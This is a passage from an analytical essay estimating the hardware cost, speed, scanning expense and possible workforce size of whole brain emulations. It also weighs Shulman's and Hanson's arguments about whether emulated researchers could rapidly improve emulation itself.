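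The emulation as a whole gains less, because the voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron keeps changing between signals and the computer can't skip those steps. At one signal a second, the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but the neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷, so the total falls by a factor of about 44. Sorting the signals and carrying them between chips uses up part of that saving. The LessWrong author allows for a 10- to 50-fold saving and notes that published tests cover only networks small enough for a single chip. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink in busy, densely connected networks, where keeping track of the signals can take as much work as it saves.

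### What an hour would cost

After this saving, the size of the machine depends mainly on the memory needed to hold the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also adds long-term plasticity, which the 2025 report left out. Learning needs little extra arithmetic because it is slow, but each synapse has to record its recent history, which roughly doubles the memory to about five petabytes. Storing most of the numbers at half precision reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. The paper then prices H100s at $2 an hour each.

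| Case | Work saved by updating on signals | Weak synapses removed | Memory | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 10 times | none | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | 25 times | some | about 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | 50 times | most | about 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The author calls these estimates rough, and says that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, wrote most of the appendices that contain the working. The multiplications are right, but the central case depends on deleting weak synapses to save memory, which nobody has tested. Most synapses are weak and a few are strong, so an operator might delete the weakest half, or even nine-tenths. Whether a person would survive this is unknown. A network that only reacts might still work, but one that learns does so partly by strengthening weak synapses, so deleting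 them could leave it less able to learn. Without deletions, the same figures give 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour. If the records used in learning also need full precision, the memory rises to about 4.5 petabytes and the bill to over $110,000 an hour, so the top row, labelled "pessimistic", is not the worst case.

Counting in H100s somewhat overstates the difficulty. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor with 141 gigabytes of memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 25,000 of them. Chips designed around memory could reduce that number further.

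At the central figure of 20,000 H100s, an hour of work from an emulation that thinks at human speed would cost 200 times as much as an hour from a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. If the emulation thinks five times as fast, each hour of its work would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as the professional's. Either way, break-even is a long way off. Sandberg's rule of thumb was that emulations would start to compete with people when the hardware for one cost about a million dollars. At $25,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost $500 million.

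Deleting synapses and buying chips with more memory can't lower the price below about $4,600 per hour of thought, at any speed. The neurons' own arithmetic takes 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations for each second of thought, which would occupy about 2,300 H100s at half precision even if memory were free and every chip ran at its peak. Only simpler neuron models or cheaper arithmetic can lower that minimum. Electricity is a smaller obstacle, but not a trivial one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could use 14 megawatts, which would cost nearly $1,000 an hour at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. A brain uses about 20 watts. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation also needed far more energy than a brain, and in some it needed more than the world's electricity production.

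### Paying for the scan

An emulation requires a brain scan, which has to be paid for only once, however many copies are made. Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years, which the LessWrong author estimates would cost around $100 billion with current methods. The main alternative is to swell the tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. With faster optics, this might take 16,000 machine-years and cost about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined that speed with the necessary resolution.

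Both prices cover only the scanning. Turning the images into a wiring diagram has usually cost more, because people have to correct the software's mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing each neuron cost roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from about $16,500 for the first worm map. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so an affordable emulation also depends on software that can trace neurons with very little human help.

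Running one emulation continuously for a year at $40,000 an hour costs $350 million. A $4 billion scan therefore costs as much as running one copy for eleven years, and a $100 billion scan as much as running it for 285 years. The price of the scan would matter a great deal to an owner with a single copy, but less than the price of chips to an owner with several hundred.

### How fast it could think

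The machine must finish computing each 0.1-millisecond step of brain time before it starts the next. At human speed it has 100 microseconds for each step, and at N times human speed it has 100/N microseconds. In the central case, each of the 20,000 chips simulates 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron updates alone. According to the LessWrong post, an emulation might therefore reach about five times human speed.

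Even that looks optimistic on the post's own figures. Each signal that reaches a synapse moves about 64 bytes in and out of memory, which adds up to 11 petabytes a second for the whole brain at human speed, or about 6 after the central case's deletions. The 20,000 chips could move 60 petabytes a second if they accessed memory in order. But brain signals are scattered across memory, and the author expects such traffic to reach only 10 to 30 per cent of that peak, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. That would allow between one and three times human speed. More detailed neurons, with fifty compartments each instead of five, would slow the emulation to just below human speed on the same chips.

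These limits apply to a machine of a particular size. Spreading the emulation over ten times as many chips would give each chip a tenth of the work, and could perhaps make the emulation run ten times as fast at a similar cost per hour of thought, until communication between chips became the bottleneck. At a hundred times human speed, each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single exchange across a fast network. But chips may not have to exchange signals at every step, because many signals in a real brain take a millisecond or more to arrive. The chips could send signals in batches instead, which would raise this speed limit several times over.

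Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed fits this middle range fairly well. It fits less well at the slow end, because an emulation needs as much memory at a thousandth of human speed as at full speed. Emulations could retire cheaply at slow speeds, as he proposes, only if operators could move their synapse data from fast memory to something like disks.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a typical emulation running at about a thousand times human speed. A team at that speed would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, compared with about ten weeks at five times human speed. Each step would last 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 20 metres along a glass fibre, so the chips couldn't be spread around a large hall. The emulation would need compact hardware with memory and arithmetic side by side. Engineers have built some hardware like this, including Intel's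 Hala Point, an experimental brain-inspired computer with 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take 75 of these computers to hold as many neurons as a human brain, and over 1,300 to hold as many synapses. Hanson's figure may suit the economy he describes, which has spent years building hardware for emulations, but the first emulation would probably have to run on chips designed for something else.

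The largest simulation so far, at Fudan University, was far slower than any of this. It used about 14,000 graphics processors, and Asimov Press gives its speed as 1/120 of real time. At that speed, an eight-hour working day would take 40 days. An earlier account, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), gives a faster speed of 65 seconds of computing for each second of brain time, with neurons firing seven times a second on average.

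This machine simulated the simpler kind of neuron and 47.8 trillion synapses, fewer than a third of the number in the estimates above. *Digital Twin Brain* attributes the slowness to memory and communication rather than arithmetic. The LessWrong estimate has a similar number of chips running a harder model 300 to 600 times as fast. Newer chips and skipped updates would account for part of that improvement. Better software could add more, since engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI training over thousands of chips and neuroscientists have only begun to do the same with brain simulations. But the measured speed of 1/120 of real time is a better guide than the calculated speed of five times real time if sending signals between thousands of chips remains the bottleneck after skilled people have worked on it.

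### How little computation might be enough

All these figures are for copying the brain's machinery. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead estimated how much computation it would take to do what the brain does by any method. His main approach was to multiply the number of signals that cross synapses each second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, by 1 to 100 operations per signal. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough with the right software, though he warned that this software might be very hard to write. Fifteen H100s could supply that much computation for $30 an hour.

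Other approaches have given figures in the same region or somewhat higher. AI Impacts reports that Eric Drexler compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs, and estimated less than 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. AI Impacts based its own estimate on the rate at which the brain passes messages. Computers that pass messages at that rate can typically perform between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second.

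The detailed scenario's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second is about 14,000 times Carlsmith's figure, but programmers already know how to avoid much of that computation. If the computer updates synapses only when signals arrive, they need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is within Carlsmith's range. Most of the remaining computation goes to recalculating every compartment of every neuron 10,000 times a second. *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (Andregg, 2023) argues that emulation may be easier than people assume if simulating the brain at the level of circuits is enough. If that is right and simple neurons will do, the total drops to about 2 × 10¹⁶, or 150 H100s at half precision. The emulation would still need tens of thousands of chips for its memory, so simpler neurons would mostly let it run faster rather than on fewer chips.

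Memory is also the reason to doubt that $30 an hour could ever be enough to run an emulation of a particular person. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, or about a twentieth of a bit per synapse. Carlsmith estimated the processing needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, which doesn't require storing a particular person's memories. His figure applies to an emulation only if nearly all the information in the synapses is redundant and someone finds out which part isn't. Finding that out would take a level of understanding of the brain that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

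Training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation might compress it without anyone having to understand how it works. AI developers often shrink their own models this way, which they call distillation. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the small network could learn from the activity of each region, and training might go quickly. If it has to learn from behaviour alone, it gets far less information per hour. The LessWrong author guesses that imitating a person's next few seconds would take fairly few resources, but is much less confident about imitating how their beliefs and memories develop over months. Learning that would require examples that last for months. At $8,000 an hour, a year of one emulation's experience would cost about $70 million, which a large AI company could afford, but an emulated person would have to live through that year to produce the data.

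## How many emulations could run once they cost less than human workers?

On 2026 hardware, an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as that of a senior professional at $200 an hour. If emulations could be built today, few employers would want one until that cost fell. But nobody can build one yet, and computing may become much cheaper before anybody can. In that case, the first emulation might cost less than a human worker, and enough computers would already exist to run a great many copies.

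### Which technology comes last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expected step-by-step progress to produce brain scanning, cell models and enough computing power by very roughly the middle of the century. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he also pointed out that the order in which these arrive affects how much warning people get.

Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, described an emulation that starts out expensive, as it would if computing power were the last required technology to arrive. Its makers would first try to produce a sane and cooperative copy, then look for details they could leave out. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten fairly easily, but thought further savings would be harder to find. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the brain works. Hanson answered that the first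 emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed.

Makers of emulations would start selling them when the cost fell well below the pay in some profession whose members they could scan. Emulations would enter the best-paid desk jobs first and lower-paid work later. If the cost halved every two and a half years, for example, it would take about eight years to fall from $200 an hour to $20. People in middle-income jobs would have most of that time to see how emulations affected better-paid workers, such as lawyers.

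If cheap computers and good scans existed for decades before anyone worked out how synapses change, that one discovery could turn stored scans into workers, running on computers people had bought for other purposes. Sandberg warned that such a breakthrough could come suddenly, after society had stopped watching a field that seemed to be making no progress. If enough computing power were the last requirement met, working emulations of small animals would give people years of notice.

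A delay in scanning would also let a hardware surplus build up, but Sandberg thought the delay might leave only a few brains to copy. If the first 400,000 emulations were copies of a dozen people, they would have only those people's skills and would need to retrain before doing other jobs. At five times human speed, a three-year course would take them about seven months.

The animal models of 2026 suggest that computing power is not the main obstacle, at least for small brains. An ordinary computer can easily run the worm models, but they still don't learn. If only computing power were missing, worm and fly emulations would already work. For human brains, the computing power needed depends on how much detail an emulation must include. The physicist Richard Jones, whose objection the reading group mentions, argues that it would have to simulate individual molecules, which he considers infeasible.

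### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg built a Monte Carlo model in 2014 to estimate when emulation might arrive and which technology would delay it. He picked a random value for each uncertain input, calculated the arrival date, and repeated this 100,000 times to turn guesses about the inputs into a range of possible dates.

He drew the necessary level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and this determined C, the number of operations a second that an emulation needs. The budget B ranged from a million to a billion dollars, with each factor of ten equally likely. For M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, he fitted S-shaped curves to historical data, on the assumption that physical limits will eventually stop the improvement. The hardware is ready in the first year in which:

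M(t) × B ≥ C

Serious work on scanning starts at a random date within 30 years and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Work on turning scans into running models starts on the same date, but Sandberg gave it a standard deviation of 30 years because nobody can say how long an open-ended scientific problem will take. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

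The median date was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent fell before 2040. These figures exclude the one-fifth of scenarios in which computers stop improving before they can run an emulation. Sandberg also tried different historical data, and then steady exponential growth instead of the S-shaped curve.

| Assumption about computing power | Middle arrival date | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Hardware never good enough |
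|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | most | few | few | none |

Changing the data set alone reverses the estimate of which technology will probably come last. Sandberg called these percentages highly model-dependent and said the exercise mostly combined his own guesses. It is useful for showing how much the results depend on each guess.

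He also calculated the "overshoot," the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of hardware could run when the first one works. A million dollars was his rule of thumb for the hardware price at which an emulation could compete with human workers. That would buy 40 H100s at $25,000 each. Renting the same 40 costs $80 an hour in total, so his threshold is close to a professional wage.

When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the overshoot (the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computers could run) lies between 0.001 and 1, so the first emulation needs between a million and a billion dollars' worth of computers. When scanning or neuroscience is last, the overshoot can take almost any value. The densest half of Sandberg's scenarios lies below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁶, a million dollars' worth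 of computers could run more than a million emulations for every person alive.

Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take such cases, and his hardware curves give good reason to discount them. His middle curve reaches 7.7 × 10²⁶ instructions a second per dollar in 2100. An H100 performs about 2.7 × 10⁹ operations a second per dollar, so reaching the middle curve's level would take about 58 doublings, or one every 15 months for the rest of the century. The top 5% of his curves pass 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second per dollar. Sandberg cites an estimate that a kilogram of matter, computing with single atoms, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

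His budget, however, now looks too small. At $25,000 a chip, the H100s in xAI's Colossus would cost $2.5 billion, well above his maximum for a whole emulation project. In the central estimate, the chips for one emulation would cost $500 million, which is within his range. By his test, there is already enough computing power to emulate a brain at the level of detail assumed in 2025, and only the scans and cell models are missing. If the cell's chemistry also matters, hardware could still be the last of the three to be ready.

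If computing power has already passed the test, the surplus grows each year until the other technologies are ready. Suppose the first emulation works in 2064 and would cost $40,000 an hour to run on 2026 hardware. If that cost halves every two and a half years, the emulation will cost about $1 an hour when it first runs. If the cost halves every five years, it will be about $206 an hour, almost exactly the professional's wage. Small differences in how quickly computing improves would therefore determine whether emulations enter the economy slowly or suddenly, even if the arrival date were the same.

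### The workforce at break-even

A simple calculation gives the largest number of emulations that could run when they first match a human wage. If the world has K chips, each renting for r dollars an hour, and comparable human work costs w dollars an hour, the number is:

N = K × r / w

The formula leaves out the hardware that one emulation needs because the break-even point determines how much that hardware costs. An emulation that costs $200 an hour uses $200 worth of chip time each hour, whatever chips it runs on.

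The figures that follow are an illustration. A projection made for the *AI 2027* scenario put the world's stock of AI chips at 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At $2 an hour each and a wage of $200:

N = 40,000,000 × $2 / $200 = 400,000

400,000 emulations could run at once at human speed, or 80,000 at five times human speed. They could work around the clock if operators replaced each tired copy with a rested one. That would come to 3.5 billion hours of work a year, or about two million full-time jobs.

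Emulations at break-even could do about one per cent of the world's paid work by value, and only if they used every AI chip in existence. Renting all those chips for a year would cost about $700 billion, while labour receives about half of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Two million extra workers would be a small addition to the world's 3.6 billion or so, but they could ruin a single profession. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, for example, and fees would collapse if that number more than doubled in a year.

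The same projection gave 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and 100 million for the end of 2027. The next table shows how many emulations could run at once, with the rent still at $2.

| H100-equivalents | Rental value per year | Emulations at $200 an hour | At $20 an hour | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million | $315 billion | 180,000 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| 40 million | $700 billion | 400,000 | 4 million | 40 million |
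| 100 million | $1.75 trillion | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |

The number of emulations that could run at break-even (N) grows only if the world spends more on computing or emulations can compete for lower-paid work. If the number of chips (K) doubles while the rent for each one (r) halves, total spending (K × r) stays the same, and so does N.

Shulman's 2008 post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, gave a much larger estimate. He wrote that a government could give an emulation project a large share of the country's server farms. Since an emulation would cost less than a highly paid human, this would allow "many millions of copies to run at real-time speeds immediately". At $200 an hour each, ten million emulations would need hardware that rents for $17.5 trillion a year, which is 25 times the rental value of all 40 million chips and about 15 per cent of world output.

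A country with a quarter of the chips could run 100,000 emulations at break-even. Running ten million on the same chips would require emulations that cost $2 an hour. Shulman's number is therefore plausible only if emulations cost far less than break-even when they arrive, or if the world by then spends many times more on computing.

His argument can still hold with a smaller number, though. He was comparing the emulations with the staff of the project that made them, which he put at thousands of people. Working around the clock, 100,000 emulations would do as much as nearly half a million full-time employees. That is about a hundred times the staff of a project with 5,000 people, even before the emulations find ways to make themselves cheaper.

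### Far below break-even

If the first emulation costs $2 an hour, a hundredth of the professional's wage, all 40 million chips together could run 40 million emulations. That would be enough to fill nearly 200 million full-time jobs, or about one in 18 jobs worldwide.

If that work still sold for $200 an hour, it would bring in $70 trillion a year, more than all the world's workers earn. Customers couldn't pay that much, so the price of professional work would have to fall far. Owners would then move emulations into jobs that pay $50 or $20 an hour, which would still be many times their $2 cost. Workers in those jobs would face competition from emulations without an eight-year wait for emulations to get cheaper.

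The same calculation converts Sandberg's overshoot into a number of workers. At an overshoot of one, an emulation costs about $80 an hour to run, and the chips of 2026 could run a million such emulations. With the same spending on chips, each further unit of overshoot adds another million. Hardware-limited scenarios, with overshoots from 0.001 to 1, would therefore start with between a thousand and a million workers. An overshoot of 1,000, at the edge of his densest region, gives a billion emulations running at once. They could do the work of nearly five billion people, which is more than the human workforce.

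### What would soften the jump

Break-even calculations give the number of emulations that could run if every chip owner switched to them. At exactly break-even, hardly any owners would switch, because each chip already earns $2 an hour from other customers, mostly AI companies, and an emulation could pay no more than that.

Emulations would have to outbid those customers, which would raise the rent. Suppose that half the chips become available only if the rent doubles to $4. An emulation that needs 100 chips would then cost $400 an hour and lose money. One that needs 50 chips would cost $200, and 20 million chips could run 400,000 of them. Each emulation would therefore have to run on half as many chips as the simple calculation requires before 400,000 could find work.

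If an emulation's work were worth far more than the rent on its chips, higher rents would affect who profits from emulations more than how many run. The operator of an emulation that needs one chip could outbid almost any other user, so nearly every chip might switch to running emulations. Rents would rise from $2 towards the value of the emulation's work, and most of the gain would go to the owners of the chips. Employers would get only a modest discount until factories had made many more chips. A government that requisitioned the chips would avoid the bidding, which is one reason Shulman's version is so much faster than a commercial one.

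Existing chips may also have too little memory. A hundred H100s have eight terabytes of fast memory, while estimates for one emulation run from one to several thousand terabytes. Break-even therefore requires either much more compact emulations or hardware with much more memory per dollar. Existing chips can run emulations if programmers find a way to compress them, but if the saving comes from a new kind of memory, the first workforce can grow no faster than factories can make machines with it. Counts of H100-equivalents don't reflect this limit because they measure chips by their speed at AI work.

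Hanson also expected customers to adopt emulations slowly. Sellers might need months or years to win regulatory approval and learn how to market emulations, and employers would have to reorganise their work around them. Shulman replied that an emulation project could sell music, books and computer games online without revealing who made them. People spend a few hundred billion dollars a year on these products, so the sales could pay for many chips. But a project that took even a tenth of that money would attract attention, and many better-paid services, such as surgery and court work, can't be sold anonymously.

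Poor reliability would also limit how many emulations run at first. Emulations that need a reset every evening can do self-contained tasks but not most whole jobs, so there might not be enough suitable work for 40 million of them even if hardware were free.

### Investment before break-even

Some people would pay for emulations long before they were worth hiring. Hanson thought a project with a one per cent chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, which implies that success would be worth $100 trillion. Private investors wouldn't fund such a project until it cost less than a billion dollars, partly because they would keep only a small share of the benefits and partly because they couldn't tell sound proposals from crazy ones. To break even on average at a billion dollars, an investor would need to keep $100 billion if the project succeeded, or a thousandth of its value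 to society.

A hardware surplus is more likely because other industries pay to improve computers, but few of them need a complete scan of a human brain. If investors wait to fund scanning and cell models until emulation looks nearly feasible, computers will have improved in the meantime. Companies have widened computing's lead over scanning and cell models by buying chips to train and run AI.

Economist James Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) described how an expensive first emulation might come about. Miller noted that good hardware can make up for poor software, and that whoever succeeded first would be guaranteed a place in history. A group with $300 million could therefore rent about $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times for the thousand hours needed to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might think at a tenth of human speed.

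His figures have held up well. In 2026, $300 million would rent 150,000 H100s for a thousand hours, and those chips would cost $3.75 billion to buy. On the central estimate, a thousand hours of one emulation would cost only $40 million. If scans and cell models were ready, a rich enthusiast could pay for the demonstration now, though emulations running at human speed would still be 200 times too expensive to compete with human workers. If costs then halved every two and a half years, the public would have about 19 years between the demonstration and break-even. If costs halved every year, the public would have less than eight years.

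Miller expected the demonstration to change people's behaviour well before emulations changed the economy. Students could avoid the professions that emulations would enter first, workers could save more and buy shares in chip companies, and legislatures could decide whether an emulation can own property or refuse a job. Yudkowsky, who uses "foom" to mean a sudden leap in an AI's power, wrote in the comments on Hanson's post that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and took it to mean that most such leaps would be slow enough for ordinary investment to handle.

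The eventual jump could also be larger because investors who expected emulations to be profitable in five years would build data centres and power stations for them in advance. If those investments doubled the rental value of the world's chips, twice as many emulations could start at break-even. A leading project might also keep its emulations off the market after they became profitable. Shulman thought the project would gain by improving them in private, because selling them would risk leaking the design. When it started selling, its emulations might already be far cheaper than human workers. Hanson doubted that anyone could wait long, with so much revenue available and rivals close behind.

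Miller's prediction of a long warning depends on the first emulation being expensive. If computing gets cheaper for decades before the missing cell models arrive, the first successful human emulation could already cost less than hiring the person who was scanned. Any warning would then have to come from work on animals. A mouse emulation that learned and remembered like a real mouse would be a strong sign that human emulation was close, but other researchers might be able to apply the same methods to a human brain within only a few years.

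## Could emulated researchers rapidly improve emulation itself?

If an emulation costs less than a human worker, the project that made it could use copies of it as engineers to make emulations cheaper, faster and more dependable. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argued that this could set off an explosion of improvement. He expressed the argument as a small mathematical model, but solving the model gives a different result from the one he described.

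### Copying the engineers

Shulman supposed that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers, who would learn many of their skills on the job. Until the first cheap emulation exists, the project can speed up only by finding and training more people like them. Afterwards it can rent more chips and run another copy of its best engineer, who already knows the design, so hardware replaces expert staff as the limit on progress.

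The process Shulman described requires emulations that know the field, so one of the project's own experts would have to volunteer for a fatal scan or have died recently. A copy of anyone else would have to learn the field first, and five years of study would take a year at five times human speed. The copies must also stay reliable for weeks at a time. The process might therefore start well after the first emulations go on sale.

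In his model, s is the research done so far, measured in researcher-years. The project has h units of hardware, and each unit can run e emulated researchers. Research accumulates at the rate:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The efficiency e depends on total research s because research makes emulations cheaper to run. Shulman didn't specify the relationship between them, but a simple choice is to make e proportional to s^a. Each doubling of total research then multiplies efficiency by 2^a, so doubling efficiency takes twice the research if a is 1 and four times the research if a is 0.5.

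Suppose the project starts with N emulated researchers and s₀ researcher-years of past work. After t years:

s(t) = s₀ × [1 + (1 − a)(N/s₀)t]^(1/(1 − a)), if a is not 1

s(t) = s₀ × exp(Nt/s₀), if a = 1

When a is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. When a is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after s₀/((a − 1)N) years. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so something outside the model has to stop the growth.

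Suppose there are 400,000 emulated researchers, each counted as one full-time person. All the AI chips of 2026 could run about that many at break-even. Suppose also that past work totals 20,000 researcher-years, the equivalent of 5,000 people working for four years.

| a | First doubling of efficiency | Second doubling | Third doubling | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 days | 73 days | 146 days | 11 times the original |
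| 1 | 13 days | 13 days | 13 days | nearly 500 million times |
| 1.5 | 8 days | 6 days | 5 days | infinite after 37 days |

Even the fading case is impressive. An elevenfold gain would cut the cost of an emulation's work from $200 an hour to about $18.

In this form of the model, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but only *a* determines whether the doublings get longer or shorter. If a project had ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling and *a* were 0.5, the first three doublings would take about four, seven and 15 days. That differs from Shulman's claim that this much hardware would bring "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". *Why AI may not foom* uses a similar model for an AI that improves itself, in which doubling the hardware also halves the wait for each upgrade and diminishing returns are a separate question.

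Hardware still matters a great deal to outside observers. A project with one per cent of the world's chips could run 4,000 emulated researchers, which is fewer than its human staff. If *a* = 1, those emulated researchers, working without human help, would take three and a half years to double their efficiency.

A weaker version of Shulman's claim holds if the equation still includes the human staff. If a project can run only 100 emulations, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency adds ten researchers to a staff of 5,000, which is negligible feedback, but if it can run 400,000, the same gain adds 40,000. With more hardware, feedback outweighs human effort sooner, although *a* still determines what happens after that.

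The amount of past research matters as much as the hardware. If improving emulation means adding to decades of general neuroscience, past work might total two million researcher-years instead of 20,000, and the 13 days would become three and a half years.

### Evidence on returns to research

Nobody can measure *a* for emulation, because there is no working emulation to improve. The closest evidence comes from other software. Most of it is recent, because economists want to know whether AI systems could improve themselves in the same way.

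Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates a quantity that corresponds to a. He pools an estimate of how fast the computing needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen with three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient, and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. When staff grows at a constant rate, the total research ever done grows at the same rate, so a is the ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

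He compares his figure with published estimates for other kinds of software. The last column below applies each central estimate to the 400,000 emulated researchers, assuming nothing else limits them.

| Software | Central estimate of a | Range | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 11 months |
| AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 95 days |
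| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 53 days |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 20 days |

A limited gain can come quickly even if a is below 1, the threshold between fading and runaway growth that economists pay most attention to. The estimate for chess is below 1, yet it still implies a thousandfold gain within a year. The same gain would take three years if a were 0.7 and a century if it were 0.5. A value near the bottom of these ranges would slow the researchers down a lot, and the data don't rule that out.

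The estimates may also be too high. AI companies bought far more computing for experiments while they were hiring, but Tadepalli's ratio is calculated as if staff produced all the progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recommend weighting each research input by its share of company spending. If computing made up half the spending and grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total stock of chips has, Tadepalli's 1.07 would fall to about 0.9.

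Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates higher returns to research. It compares progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of researchers, and concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. Outside software, research has generally become harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

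Some obstacles in AI research would matter less for emulations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The gain may fall short partly because AI systems do some research tasks well and others badly, so people still have to do the tasks that AI does badly. A dependable emulation of a good researcher could do all the desk work that the researcher could.

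In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to take over research tasks fast enough and to become efficient fast enough. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, and the efficiency condition held in 56 per cent. Emulation might remove the first condition, but that would make only a modest difference. Tadepalli warns against reading such percentages as probabilities.

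Other differences make emulation harder to improve than AI. The people who improved chess programs understood how those programs chose a move, and could replace one method with a better one. Emulation engineers would be trying to simplify a design they had copied without understanding. They could reduce the computing required by reorganising the calculations, but would often have to guess which biological details a mind can do without. The AI estimates make a value of *a* near 1 plausible for emulation, but are weak evidence for any particular value.

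### Running out of savings

If Hanson was right that the first savings would come easily and later ones would be much harder, a would start high and then fall. Shulman's argument depends on how many of the easy savings would be left when emulated researchers became affordable.

That depends on how emulations became affordable. If they reached $200 an hour because chips became cheaper, while the program stayed the same, engineers might still cut the hardware an emulation needs from the central estimate of 20,000 H100s towards the 15 implied by Carlsmith's very optimistic figure, a gain of up to 1,300-fold. If engineers had already reached that price by making the program run on 100 H100s, at most a sevenfold gain would remain.

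Shulman found it encouraging that human engineers would still be making good progress when emulations became cheap enough to hire, since that progress would have made them affordable. This holds only if better software accounted for most of the fall in cost, in which case much of the possible saving would already have been made. If cheaper chips lowered the cost instead, more savings would remain, but the project's record would provide little evidence of how fast anyone could achieve them.

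If efficiency can improve only sevenfold, the 400,000 emulated researchers would reach that limit in about seven months with a at 0.5, or in five weeks with a at 1. Either would be very fast by ordinary standards, but after that the number of emulated researchers could grow only as fast as the hardware.

Progress can also stall when one part of a program improves and another doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". If a program has two necessary parts with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their costs add up, its overall efficiency A is given by:

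1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A can't exceed A₁, however large A₂ becomes. This limit applies to skipping updates to idle synapses, because the neurons still need as much computing as before.

### Too many researchers at once

Shulman's equation assumes that 400,000 researchers achieve eighty times as much as 5,000. In practice, they would duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. Economists usually allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ between 0 and 1:

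ds/dt ∝ (h × e)^λ

If λ is 0.5, a group eighty times as large works only about nine times as fast. The 400,000 emulations would then do as much as 45,000 researchers would if a larger group caused no extra duplication. With a at 0.5, their efficiency would not quite double in the first year, instead of rising elevenfold. With a at 1, it would rise four and a half times. Runaway growth would require λ × a to exceed 1, so a would have to be above 2.

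The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. The published estimates for AI already reflect the duplication that occurred as companies grew, so multiplying them by λ would count that duplication twice. But those companies were growing about 2.4-fold a year, while an emulation project might grow eightyfold in an afternoon, so the estimates may understate how much of its work would be duplicated.

Tadepalli objects to the standard model of research because it implies that enough first-year students could replace one outstanding scientist. An emulation project can avoid that problem by copying the outstanding scientist, but thousands of copies of one person would share blind spots and could duplicate one another's work more than a human staff would. Scanning several researchers with different training would help.

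Running fewer copies at higher speed would also help. With about the same amount of computing, the project could run 80,000 researchers at five times human speed. With λ at 0.5, they would achieve more than twice as much as 400,000 at human speed, because fewer would be working at the same time.

### Waiting for the tests

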